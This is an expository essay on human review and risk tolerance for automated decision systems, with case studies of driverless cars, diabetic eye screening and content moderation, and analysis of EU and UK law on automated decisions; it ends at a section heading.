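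A common reply to these critics is that a person must remain responsible and be able to hear appeals. Green does not want governments to abandon human judgment either, and van Terheyden's case shows its value, because the outside doctor had the medical record and no job at Cigna to protect. Keeping this role for people requires a reviewer who can reverse decisions and a manager who answers for the system's results, but neither has to sign every case. Appeals also cannot replace other checks. If 10% of 300,000 denials were wrong and 5% of the wrongly denied patients appealed, a perfect appeals process would correct only 1,500 of the 30,000 errors. The insurer would also need to audit a random sample of uncontested denials.

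### Remedies and what they cost

**Judging first.** A reviewer can record a decision before seeing the model's answer, so that the answer doesn't become the starting point. Green reports experiments in which people made better decisions with algorithms when they did this. Recording the first decision also lets the bank see how often an analyst changed it after seeing the score, and whether the change was right. But the analyst has to judge every case in full, so the model saves no time. Mitchell and colleagues add that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance.

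Reviewers are more useful if they can see something the model did not, such as the clinical histories that helped the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study. Gathering this information takes time and may raise privacy problems. An explanation of the model's answer is easier to provide, but it isn't independent because it comes from the same system. Green cites studies in which explanations increased people's trust in recommendations even when the recommendations were wrong.

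An organisation can test a reviewer by planting known errors in the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. If it plants one in every 100 cases, the reviewer in the earlier example will see one an hour, and the organisation will have 50 results after 50 hours. If the reviewer catches 40 of the 50, the true detection rate is probably between 67% and 89%. Collecting 50 real errors would take about 500 hours, and the organisation would learn of the missed ones only if someone found them later.

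The test takes about 1% of the reviewer's time, plus the work of preparing realistic errors. If the planted errors are too obvious, the test will overstate how well the reviewer catches real ones. The organisation must also make sure that a missed planted error has no real effect, for example by using a copy of an old fraudulent payment. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such tests but warn that they are a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to rate employees. They give no figures for how much planted errors improve detection, so the main reason to use them is to measure how well reviewers catch errors.

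**Limits on workload.** Breaks, rotation between tasks and a cap on cases per hour are sensible responses to fatigue, although Mitchell and colleagues do not measure their effects. The cost of slower review is easier to calculate. At $40 an hour, checking 1,000 cases costs $400 if each takes 36 seconds and $2,000 if each takes three minutes. With one error per 1,000 cases, the slower review is worthwhile only if an error costs more than $2,000, even if the reviewer catches every error.

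**Authority to refuse.** Reviewers need to be able to stop a decision without missing a target or harming their careers. Mitchell and colleagues would remove volume targets and keep the reviewer's job separate from that of anyone who benefits from an approval. But more freedom also allows more bad overrides, like those most bail judges made in Angelova and colleagues' study. Making overrides harder would discourage good ones too, so it is better to tell reviewers how their overrides turned out. A manager who wants written reasons for overrides could also ask for them on a random sample of approvals, so that approving is not always easier.

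**Fewer, better-chosen reviews.** Reviewing all 10,000 payments at 36 seconds each would take the bank's analyst 100 hours, and one payment in 75 would be a fraud. If he reviewed only the 950 payments in the 5% and 20% groups, he could spend three minutes on each and finish in under 48 hours. One in 14 of those payments is a fraud, so he would see frauds often enough to stay alert. Of the six remedies, this has the best support from a large trial. The MASAI breast-screening trial saved radiologists' time without raising the rate of missed cancers beyond the trial's limit.

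The drawback is that nobody looks at the other payments, so the bank should also check a random sample of payments the system let through. Among 200 payments from the lowest group, an analyst would normally expect to find no frauds or perhaps one. If a new kind of fraud had raised the rate to 3%, the sample should contain about six.

### Signs that review has become nominal

The time spent on each case can reveal the worst failures, since nobody can study a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Averages are less useful for slower reviews. A reviewer who averages 36 seconds per case may be working sensibly, spending five seconds on each of 90 easy cases and just over five minutes on each of ten hard ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that do not rise for more complex cases, and checking whether reviewers ask for more information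 when the stakes are higher. None of this proves that someone is paying attention, because a case can stay open on a screen while the reviewer is away.

The override rate is even easier to misread. Suppose a system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong, and three reviewers each check every decision.

| Reviewer | Override rate | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors left |
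|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 1% | 90 | 10 | **20** |
| Objects at random | 1% | 1 | 99 | 198 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The attentive reviewer and the one who objects at random have the same override rate, but the one who objects at random does more harm than someone who approves everything. The better and worse bail judges also had similar override rates. Green notes that some European and British guidance treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. A manager who responded to this guidance by demanding more overrides could turn the reviewer in the bottom row into the one in the middle row.

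A low override rate can mean either that the reviewer is inattentive or that the system is rarely wrong. If the system makes one error per 1,000 cases, even a perfect reviewer will override only 0.1% of them. To interpret the override rate, we need to compare it with the system's error rate, measured by an independent audit. If 5% of the system's decisions are wrong and the reviewer overrides 1%, at most a fifth of the errors are being corrected. If the override rate falls over several months while the error rate stays the same, the reviewer has probably become less attentive or less willing to object.

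The share of planted errors that a reviewer catches is the most direct of these signs, but the organisation also has to consider the false alarm rate, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. When detection falls, Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a change of task or retraining.

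## Setting the tolerated risk for different applications

Once an organisation knows how often its system is wrong and how many of those errors its reviewers catch, it has to decide whether the remaining harm is acceptable. The expected-cost rule is enough for the invented bank, because the bank pays for its own mistakes and can afford every one. Systems whose mistakes harm outsiders, or are too severe to accept even once, need a risk tolerance as well as this rule. A risk tolerance is the stated amount and kind of harm that the organisation or society will accept in return for the system's benefits.

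### Where expected cost is not enough

Minimising the average loss makes sense when errors are small and frequent, because good and bad luck even out. It can be a poor guide when one error can end the business. Suppose a firm with $1 million of capital installs a system that saves $100,000 a year but has a 1% chance each year of losing $5 million. On average the firm gains $50,000 a year. Over ten years, though, it has almost a 10% chance of going bankrupt and missing out on all later savings.

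*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) discusses the case of the American trading firm Knight Capital. In August 2012 the firm installed trading software with a configuration error that reactivated old code. The software lost $440 million in 45 minutes before people stopped it, which nearly used up the firm's capital. At almost $10 million a minute, the firm would have lost about $49 million even if a supervisor had noticed the fault and stopped the system after five minutes.

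A customer whose card is wrongly blocked can try again, and $20 is a fair estimate of the trouble. But if an error kills or blinds someone, no payment or later correction to the model can undo the harm. The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), demands stricter precautions as uncertainty grows, especially if the consequences would be irreversible or would affect future generations (*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, 2001).

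Expected cost also adds up gains and losses without regard to who gets them. Suppose an automated check on housing benefit saves a million taxpayers $5 each and wrongly makes 100 families homeless. If the government values the harm to each family at $40,000, the gain is $5 million, the loss is $4 million, and the system appears worthwhile. Valuing the harm at $60,000 would reverse the answer, and improving the estimate is often the right first step. But whatever the figure, savings to a large enough number of taxpayers would outweigh the harm. Anyone who thinks there is a level of risk that nobody should have to bear for other people's savings therefore needs to set a limit on each person's risk, as well as a dollar value on the harm.

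A fourth difficulty comes from using one model everywhere. Suppose 100 hospitals each run a different model, and each model has a 1% chance per year of developing a fault that harms 10 patients before anyone notices. The expected harm is 10 patients a year, and in a typical year a fault appears in at most two hospitals. If all 100 hospitals buy the same model, the expected harm is still 10 patients a year, but 99 years in 100 pass without harm. In the remaining year, the fault harms 1,000 patients at once, and there is no unaffected hospital to take over.

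Correlated errors can also affect the same person repeatedly. If ten employers use unrelated screening tools that each wrongly reject a good applicant 10% of the time, the chance that all ten reject her is one in ten billion. If they all use the same tool with the same data, the chance is one in ten. Each employer would measure the same 10% error rate in both cases, so none could detect the difference by testing its own system. However, the developer of a shared model can correct a fault everywhere at once.

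### Four ways to set a limit

Regulators can set an absolute limit on the rate of harm. For example, under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a system failure that could kill two or more people should have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. A failure that could seriously injure or kill a small number of people has a looser limit of about one in 10 million per flight hour.

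The one-in-a-billion figure began as a rough estimate. When British regulators certified Concorde in the 1960s, they took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of these to aircraft systems, which gave a limit of one in 10 million. Checking the combined rate of all possible failures was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one in a billion. The one-in-a-billion limit therefore applies to each type of failure separately.

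Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Engineers reach a failure rate of one in a billion hours by combining parts that fail independently. If three computers each fail once in 1,000 hours for unrelated reasons, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Three copies of one AI model would not achieve this, because an input that causes an error in one copy is likely to cause it in all three. The FAA guidance also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable, and warns that meeting the numerical target is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. For a company setting a target for its AI system, these other rules are more useful than the number.

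HSE uses absolute rates for the risk of death from work activities. It treats a risk above 1 in 1,000 a year as unacceptable for all but exceptional groups of workers. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them in society's wider interest, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the people responsible must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. For major industrial sites, HSE also considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Fifty deaths every 5,000 years is an average of one death a century, which would be of little concern if only expected deaths mattered.

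The argument for an absolute limit is that it gives everyone the same minimum protection, whatever the benefits to others. But HSE notes that such limits often lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases, so they overestimate risks and demand protection at disproportionate cost. A limit can also be too loose to matter, and HSE admits that its upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate in British construction was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by the risk consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, argues that industry misuses such figures. HSE calls its limits guidelines to be interpreted with common sense.

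A second approach compares the system with the people who would otherwise do the work. This is appealing because society already tolerates the harm those people do, and refusing a safer replacement would prolong it. But it is hard to decide which people to use for the comparison. A model that drives more safely than the average driver may still be less safe than a sober one, because the average includes drunk drivers. *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds that human baselines are hard to standardise because AI systems carry out different tasks from people and perform them differently. A system that makes fewer errors overall can also harm people whom a human would have spared, and those people have a reasonable complaint despite the lower error rate.

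Regulators can also put a price on each harm averted. In 2001, HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million. This means that reducing the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, which would prevent one death on average, is worth about £10 per person. The figure is not the value of a particular person's life. A hospital could use it to judge whether to add a second check on a model's decisions. If the check costs £200,000 a year and prevents one death every ten years, it costs £2 million per death prevented.

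Pricing makes organisations spend money where it prevents the most harm. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends cost-benefit analysis because resources are limited and have other uses. HSE objects that a price does not limit the risk to any one person and leaves out ethical concerns other than the balance of costs and benefits. A regulator can partly correct for this by weighting the comparison towards safety, so that the hospital would have to pay for the second check unless the cost were grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

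The last option is a ban, which HSE considers when an activity's benefits cannot justify its risks. NIST similarly says that if severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until someone can manage those risks. A ban suits cases where nobody can estimate the probability of harm well enough to compare it with a limit. Inspectors can also enforce it without arguing about statistics. However, people go on making the decisions, and if they make more mistakes than the system would have, the ban causes harm that nobody records.

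HSE combines these methods. It sets a fixed limit that rules out the highest risks whatever the benefits, and below that limit it uses a comparison of costs and benefits to decide how much further to reduce the risk. This seems the best starting point for most AI systems that can seriously hurt people, because the limit protects whoever bears the risk, and comparing costs and benefits keeps the organisation from stopping once it meets the limit. When a system replaces work that people already do, comparing it with them is a useful extra test.

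### Who should choose the limit

NIST's framework for managing AI risks "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which NIST defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. NIST advises organisations to follow the limits in laws and industry rules and, where there are none, to define a reasonable tolerance of their own. It acknowledges that where people cannot settle a tolerance, a risk management framework may not yet be usable. NIST is now revising the framework.

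The definition fits a bank deciding how much fraud it can afford, but it fits badly when an organisation gets the benefits and other people bear the risk, because organisations accept risks more readily when the harm falls on someone else. In that case, a regulator or legislature that answers to the people exposed should set the limit. Engineers should estimate how much harm the system will do, but their expertise gives them no special authority on how much is acceptable.

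HSE's limit for accidents with 50 deaths is one example. It derives from studies of the chemical and fuel plants on Canvey Island, beside the Thames. Parliament discussed the reports, and after improvements to the plants, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. People outside government can change a limit too. After four young people died in a canoeing accident in 1993, the UK began to license companies that run adventure activities, although the historic death rate was low. HSE explains that people expect very high care from anyone who takes charge of other people's children, an expectation the death rate doesn't reflect.

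### From a tolerance to an error budget

A tolerance limits harm, but developers test for errors, so the organisation has to convert one into the other. Suppose it accepts one serious harm per 100,000 automated decisions, and 2% of wrong decisions do serious harm. Then

error budget = tolerated rate of serious harm / share of errors that do serious harm = 0.001% / 2% = 0.05%

The system may get 50 of every 100,000 decisions wrong, and one of those 50 should do serious harm on average. Srivastava and Sah express the same relationship as a formula for expected loss:

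expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given a failure and the level of automation) × average severity of the harm

An organisation can lower the share of errors that do serious harm, here 2%, without improving the model, for example by delaying each action long enough for someone to cancel it. If tests show that a supervisor stops half of the harmful errors in time, only 1% of errors do serious harm, and the tolerable error rate doubles from 0.05% to 0.1%.

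The formula is simple, but its inputs are hard to estimate. Srivastava and Sah apply it to Knight Capital by treating the $440 million loss as an expected loss and assuming a 90% chance of harm and a maximum exposure of $500 million. They conclude that the chance of failure was about 98%. But the probability of a loss can't be worked out from one occurrence, since a firm could suffer the same loss from a one-in-a-thousand accident. The formula helps to organise estimates, which have to come from other evidence.

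The 2% estimate has the same weakness. If an organisation investigates 50 wrong decisions and finds that one did serious harm, the true share could plausibly be from 0.05% to about 11%, so the error budget could be from 2% down to 0.009%. When the harm is grave, the organisation should use the stricter budget until it has investigated more errors.

It should also calculate the share of errors that do serious harm separately for each kind of error, because a single limit on all errors would let a developer meet the target by replacing many harmless errors with a few dangerous ones. Suppose 5% of false negatives do serious harm but only 0.1% of false positives do. The error budget would be 0.02% if all the errors were false negatives and 1% if all were false positives.

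A limit per decision may hide how much risk a person faces over a year. If the tolerance is one serious harm per 100,000 decisions, someone who faces 50 decisions a year has a 1 in 2,000 chance of serious harm that year. Keeping that person's annual risk to 1 in 10,000 would require a tolerance of one serious harm per 500,000 decisions, which cuts the error budget from 0.05% to 0.01%. The total number of harms also matters, since the original tolerance allows 100 serious harms a year across 10 million decisions. Showing that a system stays within its error budget requires checking a large number of decisions.

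### Driverless cars

Lawmakers have tried both comparative and absolute limits for driverless cars. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". This test excludes drunk and distracted drivers from the comparison but gives no number. A 2022 European Union regulation on automated driving systems gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but a company needs a very large fleet before its own record can show whether it meets that limit.

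Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has published the most detailed record. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around five American cities. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with police records of human drivers' crashes, which it adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

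| Crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |

The last row amounts to about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Pedestrians gain nothing from someone else's taxi ride, but they did at least as well as everyone else, with Waymo's cars having 93% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. This matters for the objection that expected cost ignores who bears the harm, because people outside the car also seem to be safer.

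These are the company's own figures, and it has to estimate what human drivers would have done. Companies must report any contact that causes damage, but many human drivers never report their crashes to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 74%, which makes little difference to the conclusion. But the comparison leaves out freeways, so it doesn't measure safety at high speed.

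An independent study gives some support. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers in the same places, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. To make the records comparable, the institute's researchers read federal crash reports and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the 736 reports described such a crash. The result is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, Carrier Management (2026) reports. At the study's rate for human drivers, there would have been about 200 crashes over the same distance. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction is probably between 59% and 75%.

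The two analyses give different results for San Francisco. Waymo's count shows 90% fewer injury crashes there than with human drivers, the largest reduction in any of the five areas. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the IIHS study found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, compared with 76% in Phoenix, and 4% more crashes than human drivers in Austin, though from a small sample. The studies cover different years and count different crashes, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that police reportability may be an inconsistent measure. Across all cities, the IIHS study found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure, so the overall result is more dependable than the figure for any one city.

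Streetsblog also calls the human driver a "way too low" standard. GHSA, the association of American state highway safety offices, takes the opposite view in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. It complains that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. The choice of which human drivers to compare against matters most where the driverless car's advantage over the average driver is small. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes as the average driver, Waymo would still have 64% fewer than they do. Careful drivers would need an injury crash rate below about a fifth of the average to match Waymo's. By the IIHS measure for San Francisco, though, Waymo would have about 30% more crashes than drivers with half the average crash rate.

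Another objection is that Waymo's cars are new and have expensive sensors, while the human average includes old cars. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that the results mainly show how well automatic emergency braking works. This is a good objection to the claim that the software drives better than a person would in the same car, but it matters less to a city deciding whether to allow the service, since its residents' safety depends on the whole vehicle. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that combined statistics can serve as publicity that plays down unusual situations, traffic jams and minor incidents, and this concern applies to the city too.

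A self-driving car also needs a threshold for braking, since a car that brakes for every shadow may be hit from behind. *Rise of the machines* reports that the independent study found Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than human-driven cars. So Waymo does not seem to have avoided hitting people in front by increasing the risk to those behind.

According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Waymo has driven too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. If its cars averaged 20 miles an hour, those 271 million miles took about 13.6 million hours. A fleet exactly at the European limit would be expected to have one or two deaths in that time, which is too few to distinguish a system that meets the limit from one that is twice as dangerous.

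Even with a good safety record, a fleet can develop a fault that affects many cars at once. Waymo has about 4,000 cars, and a faulty software update could affect many of them in the same week, before its average crash rate changed. Regulators would need prompt data to notice. IIHS warns that the current federal system is inadequate for monitoring a large expansion, and its researchers say their own method of reading each report will be unsustainable as fleets grow. They could calculate a crash rate for Waymo only because it volunteers its mileage, which companies do not have to disclose.

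### Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and eventually cause blindness. Treatment works best before the patient notices any sight loss, so doctors recommend regular examinations, but many patients don't attend. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina in an ordinary doctor's surgery. It either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year, and no doctor has to interpret the images.

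*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the decision. The researchers recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the system's answers with those of an expert reading centre, which had more detailed images. The targets they set in advance were 85% for sensitivity to more than mild disease and 82.5% for specificity. The system achieved 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, and gave a result for 96% of patients. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be somewhat below the target.

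These error rates are far higher than the 0.05% budget calculated above. If 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, the system will miss about 13 of them and wrongly refer about 84 healthy people, so almost 10% of its decisions will be wrong. Most of these errors are recoverable. A healthy patient makes an unnecessary visit to a specialist, and a missed patient can still be diagnosed at the next test if the disease progresses slowly and the patient comes back. But a tolerance of one serious harm per 100,000 patients would still be very hard to meet, because no more than about 1 in 1,300 of the missed patients could lose their sight as a result.

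Many patients would have no examination without the system, which is the stronger argument for using it. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, a randomised trial with 164 young people. Everyone offered the AI examination at their diabetes clinic was examined, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist in the usual way. Of the patients with an abnormal AI result, 64% saw a specialist.

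A rough calculation shows how much attendance matters. Suppose 100 patients have the disease. If 22 see a specialist who never makes a mistake, 22 are diagnosed. If all 100 take the AI test, it refers about 87, and if 64% of these follow the advice, a specialist sees about 56. The accuracy figure comes from adults and the attendance figures from young people at one centre, so the totals are only illustrative. In a country where nearly everyone already attends screening, the case for the same system would have to rest on its accuracy or cost.

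One system's approval is weak evidence about another. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven automated systems on images from 23,724 American veterans. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and specificity from 60% to 84%. A clinic that bought the least sensitive system because of the IDx-DR trial might miss almost half of its patients with the disease, and it would keep missing the same patients because the same model would screen them every year.

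### Content moderation

Social media companies use models to find posts that break their rules. If the model acts alone, a false positive removes a permitted post, and a false negative leaves up a threat, a fraud or an ordinary insult. No single threshold suits all of these cases, because wrongly removing a holiday photograph annoys its owner, while leaving up a fraudulent advertisement may cost a victim her savings.

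In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed how it balances these errors. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that Meta would require much higher confidence from its automated systems before they removed a post. It would focus those systems on illegal and severe violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. For less severe violations, it would generally wait for a user to report the post. Kaplan wrote that Meta removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes.

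A company that raises its removal threshold from 80% to 95% goes from treating a wrongful removal as 4 times as bad as a missed violation to treating it as 19 times as bad. I made up these percentages because Kaplan gave none, but an outsider would need the real ones to judge whether Meta's choice was reasonable for a given type of post.

Meta reported the first results in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*, saying that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of content views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta called the increases small and attributed them partly to users sharing more violating content. They are small in absolute terms, with violent content accounting for two or three more views in every 10,000. But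 that is a relative increase of 29% to 50%, and on a service with billions of users it means a very large number of additional views.

These results suggest that a higher threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, but they don't show whether the change was worthwhile. Mistaken removals fall whenever a company removes less, even if its decisions become no more accurate. Meta also measured both outcomes itself. It changed some of its rules at the same time, so a post that counted as a violation in December might not count in February. Views are also a poor measure of harm, because averages across all views reveal little about a person who receives most of the abuse, and a limit on individual risk would protect that person.

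The three applications and the bank's card payments need different limits partly because their errors differ in how easily someone can put them right.

| Application | Who acts | Can someone undo an error? | Which error is usually worse? | How the limit is set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | The car, with no human driver | Often not, if someone is hurt | Failing to brake for a person, although needless braking can also cause crashes | By law, through comparison with careful drivers or a rate of deaths |
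| Diabetic eye screening | The system refers or clears; a specialist examines those it refers | Usually at the next test, but lost sight may not return | Missing the disease | By accuracy targets in a trial that the regulator assesses |
| Content moderation | The system for severe violations; mostly user reports first for others | Often for a removed post; rarely for a serious threat or fraud that stays up | Depends on the type of post | Largely by the company, through its confidence thresholds |
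| Card payments | The system, with an analyst for the review band | Usually, with a second attempt or a refund | Missing a fraud ($200, compared with $20) | By the bank, from its expected costs |

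## Where the law requires a human decision

Some laws require a person to take part in a decision, or give people a right to human involvement, no matter how rarely the system is wrong. A useful test of such laws is a lender's clerk who sees each loan application with the model's score, can overrule the score, and agrees with it 99 times in 100. The clerk formally decides every case, but may agree so often either because the model is accurate and the clerk reads carefully, or because the clerk doesn't read the applications at all.

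### Limits on decisions a machine takes alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

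If the invented bank were in the EU, blocking one card payment would probably be too minor to count, since the customer can usually pay another way. Closing the customer's account because of a fraud score would be much more likely to count.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), has narrowed an apparent loophole in the word "solely", where one company calculates the score and another makes the decision. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the decisions.

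The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that when a score plays such a determining role, producing it is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, nobody would have to explain the refusal properly, because the agency could say it had made no decision and the bank generally wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

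If the clerk's employer buys its scores from an agency and nearly always follows them, the agency's score probably counts as the decision. The ruling applies less directly to a lender that runs its own model, because the court was concerned about a gap in legal protection when one company produces the score and another acts on it. That lender can look to guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, which count a person's involvement only if someone with the authority and competence to change the decision considers all the relevant data.

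It is still hard to tell which clerks meet that standard, since an attentive clerk and one who objects at random can have the same override rate. The SCHUFA test depends on the score's influence, so it gives the same result for both clerks. This may seem unfair to the attentive clerk's lender, but the consequence is bearable because the lender can still use the score if an exception applies. Its applicants then have a right to contest the result.

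That right is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to contest. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although information the company later gave her suggested that her credit was very good. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises its ruling that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision.

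The CJEU held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be adequate, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to show how far a change in the data would have changed the result. For example, a lender could tell an applicant that it would have accepted her if she had missed one fewer payment. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

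This kind of explanation helps an applicant whose file wrongly records a missed payment. It doesn't help her show that the lender's threshold is too strict or that the model overestimates the risk of people like her, because she would need data on other applicants' outcomes to show either.

The European Commission proposed to amend Article 22 in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, considers this clarification the most useful part of the rewrite. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, describes the proposal in *The Digital Omnibus* as weakening a key safeguard. A person could make almost any lending decision, so under a strict reading the contract exception would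 cover almost nothing. Under the Commission's reading, however, little of the prohibition would remain wherever there is a contract.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, has moved away from the Commission's version. EDRi reported that an early Council draft had dropped the change. According to Barczentewicz, the May 2026 draft still rewrote the article but restored the wording about a "right not to be subject" to such decisions, and moved the clarification about contracts to a recital, an explanatory passage that lacks the article's binding force. In the European Parliament, a joint draft report from two committees largely preserves the existing safeguards, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

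The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). In late November, the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) noted that talks can begin once the Parliament adopts its own position. Until the two agree, the existing Article 22 and the court's interpretation of it remain the law.

The UK has already loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. The Act replaced the general prohibition with permission to take most significant decisions automatically, provided the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. In the EU, an employer that wanted software to choose which staff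 to make redundant would struggle to find an exception, because a manager could make the choice and employees are hardly free to refuse consent. In the UK, the employer could go ahead with the required safeguards, subject to employment and equality law.

The British rule treats a decision as automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. This makes our clerk's involvement less likely to count as meaningful, but the answer matters less than in the EU because, even if it isn't meaningful, the lender may generally keep making decisions this way if it offers the safeguards.

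### Oversight built into the system

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. It lists some uses as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, but exempts the detection of financial fraud, so the invented bank's model would probably fall outside this part of the list. Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves strangely and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely with a button or similar procedure.

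Article 14 also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware that they may have this tendency. A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties do not apply yet. On 29 June 2026, the Council adopted a law postponing them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026), and the law entered into force the following month. It is separate from the unfinished changes to the GDPR. According to Barczentewicz, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

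Once the duties apply, our clerk could satisfy much of Article 14 without catching a single error. The screen might explain the score, a training course might cover automation bias, and a button might reverse the decision. Making the clerk aware of automation bias is a weak remedy, since the bias has persisted in experiments even after training. The rules are more useful against a lender that sets its clerk a target of 100 cases an hour, because the lender would find it hard to argue that the clerk has enough support. To check whether the oversight was effective, a regulator could ask for the clerk's results on planted errors. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require such a test, but the word "effectively" in it gives the regulator a reason to ask for those results.

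The power to stop a system helps most with faults that continue, such as a software update that makes a lender refuse everyone in one city. It doesn't help an applicant whom the system has already wrongly refused. Someone has to review her case, but most high-risk systems can satisfy Article 14 without such a review.

Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for police and border authorities if it would be disproportionate. If each person wrongly confirms half of the false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only a quarter of them. But if both rely on the same high score, they may both confirm almost half. The second check helps most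 when the person doing it hasn't yet seen the system's score or the first person's answer.

### A person for refusals only

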